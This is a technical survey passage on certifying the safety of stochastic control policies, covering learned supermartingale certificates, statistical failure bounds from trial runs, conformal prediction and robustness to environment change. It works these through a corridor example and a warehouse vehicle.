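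Suppose the corridor is continuous, so the agent can stand at any point between 0 and 6, and it still moves exactly one unit per step. The certificate V(x) = 3^(x−2), capped at 81, falls by at least 13.3% on average from every point. Its slope reaches 89 at the unsafe end, but near the target V is only 0.11 and falls by an average of just 0.015 per step. The Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part of V, so 89τ must be below about 0.015 even near the target, where V is almost flat. The cells can then be at most 0.00033 wide, and checking the decrease condition takes about 18,000 of them. If the verifier makes each cell as wide as the local decrease allows, it still needs about 2,750 cells to prove a bound of only 1.23% for a system with one variable.

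### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues reduce this cost by training the network to be the logarithm of a certificate. Their function G has to satisfy three conditions:

1. Initial condition: G(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. Safety condition: G(x) ≥ ln(1/b) in every unsafe state.
3. Expected decrease: there is a fixed ε > 0 such that ln E[exp(G(x′))] ≤ G(x) − ε in every state outside the target where G(x) < ln(1/b).

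If G meets these conditions, exp(G) is a reach-avoid supermartingale and proves the same failure bound. For b = 10⁻⁶, G has to rise by only 13.8.

The exponential in the third condition is essential. Suppose the condition asked only that G itself fall on average. In the corridor, G(x) = a(x − 2) falls by 0.6a per step on average for any positive a, so an engineer could choose a = 100 and "prove" a failure probability of e^−400. By Jensen's inequality, ln E[exp(G)] is never smaller than E[G], so the actual condition is stricter. (The paper's text draws the opposite conclusion from this inequality at one point, but the definition and the proofs are unaffected.)

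For each grid cell, the verifier now checks that ln E[exp(G(c′))] < G_low − τK, where K is computed from the Lipschitz constant of G. Moving from the centre to another state in the cell can multiply exp(G(x′)) by at most e^(τK). The allowance for unchecked states is therefore proportional to V instead of fixed, so it shrinks where V is small.

In the continuous corridor, G(x) = (x − 2) ln 3 has a slope of 1.1 everywhere, and ln E[exp(G(x′))] is at least 0.143 below G(x) at every point. The cells can therefore be 0.13 wide, so 47 are enough, compared with 18,000 for the original certificate.

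The paper gives a similar example for a required success probability of 99.99%. The figures correspond to K = 20, τ = 0.001 and a cell where G is 5, so V is about 148. The logarithmic check requires the average next value of V to be below 145.5. A direct check of exp(G) would use a Lipschitz constant of 20/b = 200,000 and require the average to be below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. The direct check would need τ = 0.000015 to give the same limit of 145.5. The logarithmic grid can therefore be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so in two dimensions it needs less than 1/3,600 as many cells.

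### Tighter Lipschitz constants

The verifier also needs Lipschitz constants for the policy and certificate networks. Computing the smallest valid constant of a network is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds. The bound in the 2022 work is the product of each layer's maximum amplification of a change in its input, and it can be far too large.

Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is h₁ + 2h₂. Raising x₁ by 1 can change h₁ by up to 4 and h₂ by up to 1, for a total of 5. The old method doubles this total because the output layer can double a change, so its bound on the change in output is 10. But the output layer doubles only changes in h₂. Their method weights each hidden unit by its influence on the output, which reduces the bound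 to 4 + 2 × 1 = 6.

They reduce the bound further by using the fact that ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|. If both units passed on z unchanged, the output would be 2x₁ + x₂, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Averaging 2 and 6 gives a bound of 4. This is the best possible bound for the example, since the output rises by 4 per unit of x₁ when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

The calculation takes 0.2 seconds on the full-size networks. LipBaB, a more exhaustive program, usually needed over 100 seconds to find a better constant. The loop recalculates the constants every time the networks change, so a fast method is worth a slightly looser bound.

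### What the loop has proved

The table compares the original results of Žikelić and colleagues with those of Badings and colleagues on tasks with two state variables. Badings and colleagues also reimplemented the older kind of certificate to test both on the same computer. They ran each test ten times and counted it as a failure if three or more runs took over 30 minutes.

| Task | Success proved in 2022, after full initial training | Older method, reimplemented: highest success proved | Logarithmic method: average time to prove 99.9999% |
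|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 99.9%, in 699 s | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | Not tested | None | 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 80%, in 721 s | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | 80%, in 252 s | 137 s |

The smallest failure bound proved in 2022 was 3.3%, for the linear system in the experiment with briefly trained policies, with a three-hour limit on the loop. The logarithmic method proved a bound of 0.0001% in under three minutes on average. Its running time depended little on the required probability of success. For the linear system, it took 47 seconds at 80% and 42 seconds at 99.9999%.

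Both improvements contributed. On the harder layout, logarithmic certificates with the old Lipschitz bounds reached only 99%, and ordinary certificates with the new Lipschitz bounds gave no guarantee.

The results were weaker for larger systems. With three state variables, the method proved 99.9999% for a triple integrator, a larger version of the linear system, in about eight minutes. For a planar robot, it proved 99.99% but failed to prove 99.9999%. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

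With starting policies from four other reinforcement-learning algorithms, most of the two-variable tests still succeeded at 99.9999%, although longer initial training tended to slow the proof. No single set of training settings worked well on every task, so an engineer with a new system should expect some trial and error.

### Certificates in continuous time

The continuous-time certificate of Neustroev and colleagues requires the average rate of change of V to be negative at each instant until the agent arrives. For one variable with drift f and noise of strength g, this rate is f × V′ + ½g² × V″, where V′ is the slope of V and V″ is its curvature. Noise raises the average of V wherever V curves upward, because the increases from random movement in one direction outweigh the decreases from movement in the other.

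The network must have a second derivative, so it uses smooth units instead of ReLU. The verifier uses interval propagation to bound the rate over each cell, and splits cells where the upper bound isn't negative. It often has to split cells because bounds on the rate are much looser than bounds on V.

They certified two systems, each with two state variables. One was an inverted pendulum with a neural-network policy that stayed fixed throughout. The other was geometric Brownian motion, a random process in which the noise grows with the state. The loop needed an average of 3 verifications for the pendulum, at about 15 seconds each, and 11 for the other system, at about 21 seconds each.

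### Training on bounds instead of samples

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the learner and the verifier for continuous-time systems. Its penalty adds up the worst violation that the interval bounds allow in each cell, rather than measuring violations at sample points. When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions are proved to hold in every cell and training ends. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

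They tested the method on geometric Brownian motion because they could add variables without changing the form of the equations. The required success probability was 95% throughout.

| State variables | Cells | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The method of Neustroev and colleagues used 92,911 cells for the two-variable version and ran out of memory with three variables, but it was about three times faster than the new method on the inverted pendulum.

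Kong and colleagues can also train the policy and the certificate together. Their most realistic example is the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to move from near-hover to forward flight. They modelled its motion with three variables and proved that the policy succeeds with probability at least 95%, using 167,411 cells and 23 hours of computing. The three-variable geometric Brownian motion example needed only one twenty-third as many cells, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to how many cells a proof needs. The trained policy succeeded in every simulation, so the true risk of failure may be far below the proved bound of 5%.

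For ten variables, a million randomly sampled states replaced the cells, and the calculation took 94 seconds. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the certificate conditions hold everywhere except in a region of at most 0.013% of the state space under the sampling distribution. The reported success probability of 99.9994% follows only if the conditions hold in that region too.

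Even a small region where the conditions fail can cause many failures. In the continuous corridor, 0.013% of the length is a strip about 0.0008 wide. If that strip lies at position 1, every agent that starts at 2 must cross it to reach the target. A defect there could make all of those episodes fail, even though the conditions hold in the other 99.987% of the corridor.

### Value functions as certificates

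Reinforcement learning already produces a function that resembles a certificate, the policy's value function. It gives the total reward the policy is expected to collect from each state onward, with later rewards discounted. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that succeeds with probability 1 can be converted directly into a certificate.

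Suppose a corridor agent always steps toward the target and then stays there. It earns 1 for every step in the target, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. The value function is then 10 in cell 0 (the target), 9 in cell 1 and 8.1 in cell 2. Subtracting these values from the maximum of 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9. This difference falls at every step until the agent arrives.

Instead of specially training a certificate, this approach could use policy evaluation, a routine part of reinforcement learning, and then check the result. But it applies only to policies that succeed with probability 1. It can't certify the original corridor agent, which fails in 0.37% of episodes, or give a numerical bound on such an agent's risk.

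The experiments used a maze of 20 by 20 cells where each move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. Each of eight tasks was tested with a policy that always succeeds and one that does not. The check accepted the certificates for all the successful policies and rejected those for the others, in agreement with PRISM, an established program for calculating success probabilities. The paper leaves continuous systems and neural-network value functions to future work.

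### What limits the size

The main obstacle is the number of cells. The five-variable example has 342,208 cells, about as many as a uniform grid with 13 divisions per variable. At that resolution, tracking five workers in the warehouse, which takes 20 variables, would require about 2 × 10²² cells. Splitting and merging cells can reduce this number, but Kong and colleagues note that it can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Logarithmic certificates make small failure bounds take less computation to prove, but they don't remove this growth.

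Network size also matters. Badings and colleagues use three hidden layers of 128 units for both the policy and the certificate. Some other verifiers use general-purpose logic solvers, called SMT solvers, to search for a state that violates the conditions. These don't need a grid with a fixed cell size, but Badings and colleagues note that they don't scale to large networks.

These methods suit small control problems, or parts of larger systems that a few variables can describe. For example, an engineer may be able to certify how a vehicle approaches a dock, but not how it navigates a warehouse full of people.

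### What the proof relies on

A proof of a very small failure bound needs a very accurate model of the disturbances. Badings and colleagues assume that disturbances stay within a bounded range. If an engineer meets this requirement by cutting off a normal distribution at four standard deviations, the model leaves out about one disturbance in 16,000. The probability of an omitted disturbance at each step is then over 60 times a failure bound of 10⁻⁶ for the whole episode. The omitted disturbances may be harmless, but the proof doesn't show this. The engineer must also supply a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, and if it is too small, the verifier may accept a false certificate.

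The user has to trust the verifier's code but not the learner's, because a correct verifier will reject any bad candidate that a bug in the learner produces. A bug in the verifier, such as a missing cell or a wrong bound, can turn a bad candidate into a false proof. The finished certificate is just a set of network weights, so a second team can check it with its own verifier without repeating the training. Abate lists well-maintained software for computing certificates among the field's needs.

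Rounding in the verifier's arithmetic is another possible source of error, because the theorems assume exact real numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below one million are about 0.06 apart, so a verifier can't tell whether a certificate with values of that size falls by 0.01. Logarithmic certificates help with this too, because the natural logarithm of one million is about 13.8, where the spacing is about 0.000001. A rigorous verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can make it reject a valid certificate but never accept an invalid one.

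Simulation can expose large mistakes in the code, but not mistakes in the model if the simulator uses the same one. A test of 300 simulated episodes would probably show at least one failure if the true failure rate were 1%. But if the true rate were 0.01%, which is still 100 times higher than a certified 10⁻⁶, the same test would have only a 3% chance of showing a failure.

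## Bounds estimated from trial runs when the dynamics are unknown

An engineer who can't write down a system's dynamics can still run the agent many times and count the failures. If the episodes are drawn independently from the conditions the agent will face in service, the count gives an upper bound on the probability of failure per episode, at a chosen confidence level. The bound doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the method also works for systems too large for a certificate.

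### The binomial bound

Suppose an agent fails in k of n episodes. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of k or fewer failures is

B(k; n, q) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) q^i (1 − q)^{n−i},

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. This chance falls as q rises. Vincent and colleagues use as their failure bound the largest q for which it is still at least δ. The bound comes out too low only if the agent has an unusually lucky test, with a result that good or better having had a probability below δ. This happens with probability at most δ.

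With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − q)^n = δ, so the bound is about ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives the earlier figure of 300 failure-free episodes for a bound of 1%, and about three million for a bound of 10⁻⁶. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra episodes than lowering the bound, since 99.9% confidence only replaces the 3 with 6.9.

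The corridor agent fails in 0.37% of episodes from cell 2. This table shows what an engineer who doesn't know u would typically find.

| Episodes | Failures | 95% failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.57% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.91% |
| 10,000 | 37 | 0.49% |
| 100,000 | 366 | 0.40% |

With 1,000 episodes, the bound is already lower than the 1.23% from the certificate V(x) = 3^(x−2), which is valid only if the engineer knows that u is below 0.25.

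The binomial bound matches the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, and Vincent and colleagues note that no method without added randomness can improve on it. Several popular alternatives don't guarantee their stated confidence. For example, the textbook normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero whenever a test has no failures, even if the test had only five episodes.

The engineer has to choose the number of episodes before testing begins. Testing until the bound looks good enough invalidates the confidence level, and so does repairing the policy after a failure while still counting the successful runs from before the repair.

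Testing several policies and keeping the best one also makes the bound less reliable, because that policy may just have been lucky. If an engineer computes a 95% bound for each of 20 policies and picks the lowest, the confidence in that bound can drop to 0.95^20, or 36%. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by raising the confidence of each bound to 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%, which replaces 3/n with about 6/n. They tested the correction on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran each plan 30 times, aimed for 80% confidence in a bound on the chosen plan's cost, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The uncorrected bounds were right less than 80% of the time, while the corrected bounds met the target.

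### An average over starting conditions

Each trial draws a starting state as well as disturbances, so the binomial bound applies only to the failure rate averaged over starts. If one start makes up 1% of episodes and always fails, a test of 300 episodes has about a 5% chance of never drawing it.

If there are only a few possible starts, the engineer can test each one separately. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% for every one of five starting positions, the engineer needs 459 episodes without a failure from each, or about 2,300 in total. A vehicle with a continuous position has infinitely many possible starts, so separate tests can't cover them all.

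Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where only the starting state was random. Under a fixed plan, each start therefore either always succeeds or always fails. With a failure bound of 5%, up to 5% of starts, weighted by how often they occur, may fail every time.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies the binomial formula to a set of starting states that a neural network classifies as safe. In the main example, three cars must avoid each other, and the state has nine variables. Lin and Bansal sample starts from the set, simulate each one and count the collisions. Their earlier method could verify only sets with no observed collisions, so they had to shrink the set until it excluded every start that led to one. When they allowed a few collisions, the guaranteed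 safe share of starts fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, but the set grew from 56% to 81% of the state space. The guarantee doesn't identify which starts make up the remaining 0.026%.

### Simulated tests and tail costs

In one experiment, Vincent and colleagues simulated Ant, a four-legged robot that fails if its body leaves a permitted range of heights. They estimated its true failure rate from 10,000 episodes, then computed 1,000 bounds at 80% confidence, each from a new batch of 100 episodes. At least 80% of the bounds were correct, as the theorem requires.

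The bound also served as an acceptance test. A policy had to succeed at least 70% of the time, and the test could have at most a 20% chance of accepting a worse one. With ten episodes, a policy passes if it fails at most once. A policy with a success rate of exactly 70% passes about 15% of the time, but one with a success rate of 90% passes only 74% of the time. A test this small therefore limits wrong acceptances by being so strict that it also rejects many good policies.

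A failure rate does not measure how much damage each failure does, so Vincent and colleagues also bound two measures of high cost. The 99% value-at-risk is the cost that 99% of episodes do not exceed. After 299 episodes, the largest observed cost is an upper bound on this value with 95% confidence. The 99% conditional value-at-risk is the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, and it is much harder to bound. A disaster that occurs once in a billion episodes can dominate this average without appearing in a test, so the engineer must supply a maximum possible cost.

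The bound then sets the cost of a share √(ln(1/δ)/2n) of all episodes to that maximum. At 95% confidence, this share covers the entire worst 1% of episodes until n exceeds about 15,000. With 60,000 episodes, it still covers half of them.

All these bounds assume that the simulator reproduces deployment conditions, although Vincent and colleagues also derive versions that allow for a mismatch of known size.

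### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set an error margin for the next episode. The engineer trains the predictor on one part of the data and measures its errors on the rest.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle predicts where the nearest worker will walk. The engineer records the largest gap between the predicted and actual positions in each of 99 further episodes. The largest of these 99 errors is 0.8 metres. If the next episode is like the others, each of the 100 episodes is equally likely to have the largest error, so the next error exceeds 0.8 metres with probability at most 1%. The vehicle can then keep an extra 0.8 metres from the predicted path. In general, the next error is at most the k-th smallest of n recorded errors with probability at least k/(n + 1).

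This 99% averages over the draw of the 99 recorded episodes as well as the next one. If episodes are independent, a particular set of 99 has a 63% chance of giving a margin with at least 99% coverage. To raise this chance to 95%, the engineer needs 299 episodes, the same number as for the value-at-risk bound. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach, an optimisation method that imposes a requirement on a random sample of conditions instead of on all possible conditions.

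The method assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the episodes wouldn't change their joint probability. This is weaker than independence. If an engineer visits 100 warehouses once each in random order, the visits are exchangeable but not independent, because each visit removes a warehouse from the list. If a robot's motor wears out over time, its episodes aren't exchangeable, because later errors tend to be larger. Successive steps within one episode aren't exchangeable either, which is why much of the robotics work treats a whole episode as one data point.

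The margin can also break exchangeability. A vehicle that keeps a greater distance from workers follows different paths, and the workers may respond differently to it. The engineer should therefore record the errors while the vehicle is using the margin, or show that the margin doesn't affect how workers move.

### Using the steps inside an episode

Counting only failures discards most of the data. In the corridor, 300 episodes contain about 1,000 steps. If 200 of these go toward cell 6, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 0.222 on u with 95% confidence. The reach-avoid calculation turns this into a failure bound of 0.61%, compared with 1.57% from counting one failure in the same 300 episodes. The tighter bound depends on knowing the layout of the corridor and that u is the same in every cell.

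Without any such knowledge, samples may not be enough to find a certificate. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies certificates that prove that an agent reaches its target with probability 1. Consider an agent that waits in one state and moves to the target with probability p at each step. Until the data include that move, they look the same as data from an agent that is stuck forever. Seeing the move with 95% probability takes about 3/p samples, or three million if p is 10⁻⁶. Since p is unknown and could be even smaller, no sample size that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the confidence level is always enough. The same is true for checking a certificate supplied by someone else.

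Akshay and colleagues show that the problem can be solved if the engineer knows a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. For example, if no possible move has a probability below 0.2, 14 samples from a state have about a 96% chance of including any given move. Their method estimates the transition probabilities, calculates the expected number of steps to the target, and uses that number as the certificate. If the estimates are accurate enough, the certificate also holds for the real system. In their experiments, it often held even when the estimates were less accurate than the theorem requires.

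For continuous systems, one option is to learn a model of the dynamics and then prove a bound for that model. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, do this with a network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, to represent uncertainty about the dynamics. They divide the state space into regions and work backwards from the target to find a lower bound on the probability of success. They state that the result is valid only for the distribution that training produced.

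Their calculation also draws new weights at every step, although a real system's dynamics don't change that way. Suppose u is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 in the corridor. Redrawing u at each step is equivalent to setting u = 0.2 and gives a failure risk of 0.37%. If u stays the same throughout the episode, the average risk is 1.4%, almost four times as high.

### Known dynamics and unknown noise

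The scenario approach gives a stronger guarantee when the engineer knows the dynamics but not the distribution of the disturbance. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses it to bound the probability that a system ever leaves a safe region.

The method first computes a robust invariant set, a group of safe states that no disturbance can push the system out of. This step needs only the dynamics and the range of the disturbance. The method then searches for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe region and grows by a fixed factor γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches the invariant set. Since h is bounded, it can grow for only a limited number of steps, so the system must reach the set within some number of steps K. If the highest value of h before arrival is H and the starting value is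 at least β, then K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Requiring h to grow under every possible disturbance is often too strict, so Wu and colleagues require it only for M sampled disturbances. For each sample, however, h must grow at every relevant state, which they prove by algebra. They need

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples, where m is the number of coefficients in h. The guarantee then has two layers of probability:

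- With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the function h is good enough that a new disturbance breaks the growth condition with probability at most ε at any certified state.
- If it is, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K from every start in the certified set, because the disturbances at different steps are independent.

The confidence level is taken over the recorded noise, and the safety probability over future noise. The starting states are not sampled, so the bound holds for each one rather than only on average.

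In the first example, the robust invariant set fills 10% of the safe region, and requiring growth under every disturbance certifies nothing more. With ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence, the sampled method certified a set that filled 87% of the safe region in about three minutes. The failure bound is 3% for starts that need one step to reach the invariant set, 14% for five steps and 37% for fifteen. An earlier method, from *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), certified nearly the whole region, but its bound weakens with every step. After 100 steps, it guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.97^100, or about 5%.

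The largest of the nine test systems has six state variables. In that system, the robust invariant set covers 6.5% of the safe region, and the new method certifies a safety probability of at least 80% over 19% of it.

The method requires independent disturbances from a known bounded range and, in its current implementation, polynomial dynamics. It also works poorly when harmful disturbances are common. In the corridor, h must be at most 0 in cell 6. Once the sample includes one step toward cell 6, h must grow in that direction too, so it must also be at most 0 in cell 5, then cell 4, and so on down to cell 1. The method therefore certifies no start outside the target. Even a version that ignored those samples would have to count every step toward cell 6 as a failure. From cell 2, its failure bound would be 1 − 0.8², or 36%, while the true risk is 0.37%.

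### Certificates from recorded trajectories

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) bound the probability that a policy breaks its safety rules without a model of the dynamics or the noise. They use a neural network to compress each state, an image, into a short list of numbers. They then fit two linear barrier functions to these numbers from 1,000 recorded trajectories. One function marks a cautious safe region and the other marks a larger one. They calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability from the violations in the recordings.

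The safety of the states between the two regions is uncertain, so training of the policy continues on episodes that are likely to reach them. For Ant, this narrowed the bounds from 11% and 41% to 9% and 18%. For CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, it narrowed them from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15%. The same amount of extra training without this targeting left the Ant bounds at 20% and 45%.

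These figures are much weaker than a proof. The calculation assumes that every initial state is safe and that the recorded trajectories represent those in service. The published formula also gives bounds that are too low. With one fitted coefficient and no violations in 1,000 trajectories, it gives 0%, while the theorem it is based on gives 0.69% at 99.9% confidence.

### Learned estimates without a proof

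A neural network can also learn the probability of success directly. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* trains a network V on recorded pairs of successive states x and x′. The training target for V(x) is 1 if x is in the target set, 0 if x is unsafe, and the network's current estimate V(x′) otherwise. Averaging over many transitions approximates the exact backward recursion without a grid or a model, but it doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the right values.

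The paper tested the estimates in two simulated tasks with 12 state variables: a race between two drones and Hopper, a one-legged robot. In each task, it ran 4,000 episodes from each of 1,000 states to determine whether the success probability from that state was above 99%. At their standard settings, the learned probabilities classified the states more accurately than a worst-case method in both tasks. Computing them took about 3 hours for the drones and 8.5 hours for Hopper.

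The paper then used V as a shield for Hopper, which had to move forward 6 metres without falling. The main policy was fast but was trained without disturbances, while a slower backup policy was trained with them. Before each step, the shield simulated 100 possible next states and averaged their estimated success probabilities under the backup policy. It switched to the backup policy if this average was below 99%. Each test consisted of 100 episodes, repeated with 11 random seeds. V was trained on velocity disturbances of up to 0.15 metres per second.

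| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 | 83.1% | 91.0% |

The shield helped at every noise level, but at the level used in training, the agent still failed in 2.8% of episodes, almost three times the intended 1%. The paper's explanation is that the main policy led the robot into unfamiliar states.

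The switching rule may also be responsible, because a 99% threshold at each step doesn't guarantee a 99% success rate for the episode. Suppose each step of the main policy has a 1% chance of putting the robot in a state where it is certain to fall, and otherwise leaves it perfectly safe. The average success probability is exactly 99% at every step, so the shield never switches. After ten such steps, the robot has failed with probability 9.6%, even though every estimate was correct.

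The results also varied more between seeds than chance alone would explain. If every episode independently had a 97.2% chance of success, the number of successes per 100 would have a standard deviation of about 1.7, but the observed standard deviation was 4.2. The binomial formula assumes independent episodes with a single failure rate, so it shouldn't be applied to these 1,100 episodes.

### Proof and sampling compared

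| Method | Main assumptions | Smallest failure bound | Cost | Starting states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved certificate | Exact model of dynamics and disturbances | 10⁻⁶ in tasks with two or three state variables | No trials; computing grows steeply with the number of variables | Every start in the stated set |
| Counting failures | Independent episodes from the conditions in service | About 3/n at 95% confidence | n episodes, whatever the number of variables | Average over sampled starts |
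| Scenario approach of Wu and colleagues | Known dynamics; independent noise from a known range | 3% in the example above | Noise samples and minutes of computing | Every start in the certified set |
| Learned success probability | Training data resemble the states in service | None guaranteed | Hours of simulation and training | An estimate for each state |

For very small failure bounds, counting failures is practical only in simulation. If a warehouse episode lasts one minute, three million episodes take 5.7 years of continuous operation on one vehicle, or three weeks on 100 vehicles. A simulator can run them much faster, but then the bound depends on the simulator's accuracy, just as a certificate depends on its model.

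The scenario approach also needs many samples when the failure bound is small. With a full degree-4 polynomial in two variables, Wu and colleagues' formula requires about 1,500 noise samples for ε = 0.03. For a failure bound of 10⁻⁶, it would require at least 46 million, and each sample adds a constraint that h must satisfy.

An engineer can report a proof and a physical test side by side. Suppose the proof certifies a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶, and the real vehicle completes 300 episodes without a failure. If the model is right, the 10⁻⁶ bound holds for every certified start. The test bounds the average failure rate at 1%, with 95% confidence, even if the model is wrong.

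## Bounds that still hold after a change of known size or place

A certificate usually tolerates some change in the environment, because its average value falls faster than the proof requires. In the corridor, the average next value of V(x) = 3^(x−2) is u × 3V + (1 − u) × V/3, which equals V × (1 + 8u)/3. The factor (1 + 8u)/3 is 0.867 at u = 0.2 and stays below 1 as long as u is below 0.25, so the failure bound of 1.23% holds for every such u. The bound also holds if u varies between cells or steps, provided it never exceeds some fixed limit below 0.25, such as 0.249. The proof only requires V to fall on average at each step, given everything that has happened before.

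At u = 0.3 the factor is 1.133, so V rises on average and the certificate is no longer valid. The true risk is 2.8%, more than twice the certified 1.23%. At u = 0.255 the certificate is also invalid and so doesn't prove the bound, but the bound still holds because the true risk is 1.21%.

An engineer who expects a slippery floor can choose a flatter certificate in advance by using a smaller a in V(x) = a^(x−2). V falls on average whenever u is below 1/(a + 1), and the bound on the probability of failure from cell 2 is 1/a⁴.

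| Certificate | Failure bound | Valid for u below |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9^(x−2) | 0.43% | 0.204 |
| 3^(x−2) | 1.23% | 0.250 |
| 2.3^(x−2) | 3.6% | 0.303 |
| 2^(x−2) | 6.25% | 0.333 |

The certificate 2^(x−2) is valid for every u up to 0.3, with a comfortable margin, but its bound is 6.25% even if the floor stays dry and the true risk stays at 0.37%. The certificate with the tightest bound is valid only for very small changes.

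The tolerance also depends on the kind of change. The table assumes that the agent still moves one cell at a time. Suppose instead that a new fault sometimes throws it straight into cell 6. In cell 1, V = 3^(x−2) falls by only 0.044 on average, while a jump to cell 6 raises it by about 81. The certificate therefore tolerates a jump probability of only 0.055% per step, although it tolerates almost five percentage points of extra single steps toward cell 6.

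### Adding up the change over an episode

A more general rule applies without a certificate if there is a limit on how much each step has changed. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. For one step in the corridor, the distance between the distributions at u = 0.2 and u = 0.3 is 0.1. If the distribution of the next state moves by at most d in total variation, whatever the current state, the failure probability over T steps rises by at most T × d.

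The proof uses the backward recursion. Let F_k be the old risk with k steps left and G_k the new risk, and suppose that G_{k−1} is at most F_{k−1} + (k − 1)d in every state. Then

G_k(x) = E_new[G_{k−1}(x′)] ≤ E_new[F_{k−1}(x′)] + (k − 1)d ≤ E_old[F_{k−1}(x′)] + d + (k − 1)d = F_k(x) + kd.

The second inequality holds because F_{k−1} lies between 0 and 1, so moving the distribution by d changes the average of F_{k−1} by at most d. The two risks are equal when no steps are left, so the result follows for every k by induction.

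In the corridor, where d = 0.1 and T = 10, the rule limits the rise in risk to at most 100 percentage points, which gives no information. The true risk over 10 steps rises from 0.34% to 2.25%.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a slightly sharper limit of 1 − (1 − d)^T on the increase. If the old and new systems run side by side, with their random choices matched as closely as possible, they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − d. They therefore agree throughout the episode with probability at least (1 − d)^T, and differ at some point with probability at most 1 − (1 − d)^T. This lowers the limit for the corridor to 65 percentage points. No smaller limit can hold for every system, as Bian and Abate show with an example in which one state never leads to a particular event and another leads to it with probability d at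 every step.

Both limits are far too high here because they allow for every deviation ending in failure. A deviation in the corridor only moves the agent two cells from where it would have been. From cell 2, the long-run risk is 1.54% after a step up and 0.07% after a step down. Shifting 0.1 of the probability from the step down to the step up therefore raises the risk by 0.15 percentage points, compared with about 10 if every deviation ended in failure.

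The general rule works better for small errors that an engineer introduces deliberately, such as by replacing a continuous model with a grid. Bian and Abate do this for a weather model to calculate the chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three. With 1,000 humidity levels, the error is at most 0.001 per step, so their answer of 36.54% is guaranteed to be within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer, which is 36.58%. To keep the increase below 1% over a 500-step episode, d must be about 0.002%, which is a very small change for a floor or a motor.

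The distance must also cover every possible set of next states. Bian and Abate show that under a weaker definition, which compares only certain sets of states, two systems can count as nearly identical even though one is certain to reach a given state within two steps and the other never reaches it.

### Describing a set of environments

An engineer can describe a set of possible disturbance distributions and calculate the worst risk over that set, instead of correcting an old bound. This requires choosing a distance, and three are common.

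Total variation measures how much probability has moved but not how far. A set based on it therefore does not distinguish small disturbances from jumps across the room.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) under the new distribution P, where Q is the old one. It is infinite if P allows an outcome that was impossible under Q, so a set based on it can't include new kinds of events. In return, it limits how much more likely a rare event can become. For one step in the corridor, the divergence of u = 0.3 from u = 0.2 is 0.028. Divergences add up over steps, so ten steps give at most 0.28. If an event had probability q before the change and q′ after it, then

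q′ ln(q′/q) + (1 − q′) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.28.

For q = 0.34%, this limits q′ to about 11%, far below the 65% from total variation.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is found by moving probability to turn one into the other, multiplying each amount moved by the distance it moves, and taking the smallest possible total. Suppose an engineer has recorded a list of wind disturbances, and a steady draught now adds 0.01 metres per second to each. If none of the new values matches a recorded one, the total variation distance is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. In the corridor, moving a probability of 0.1 from a step down to a step up covers two cells, so it adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the total. A Wasserstein radius of 0.2 therefore allows exactly the values of u up to 0.3, if no other moves are possible.

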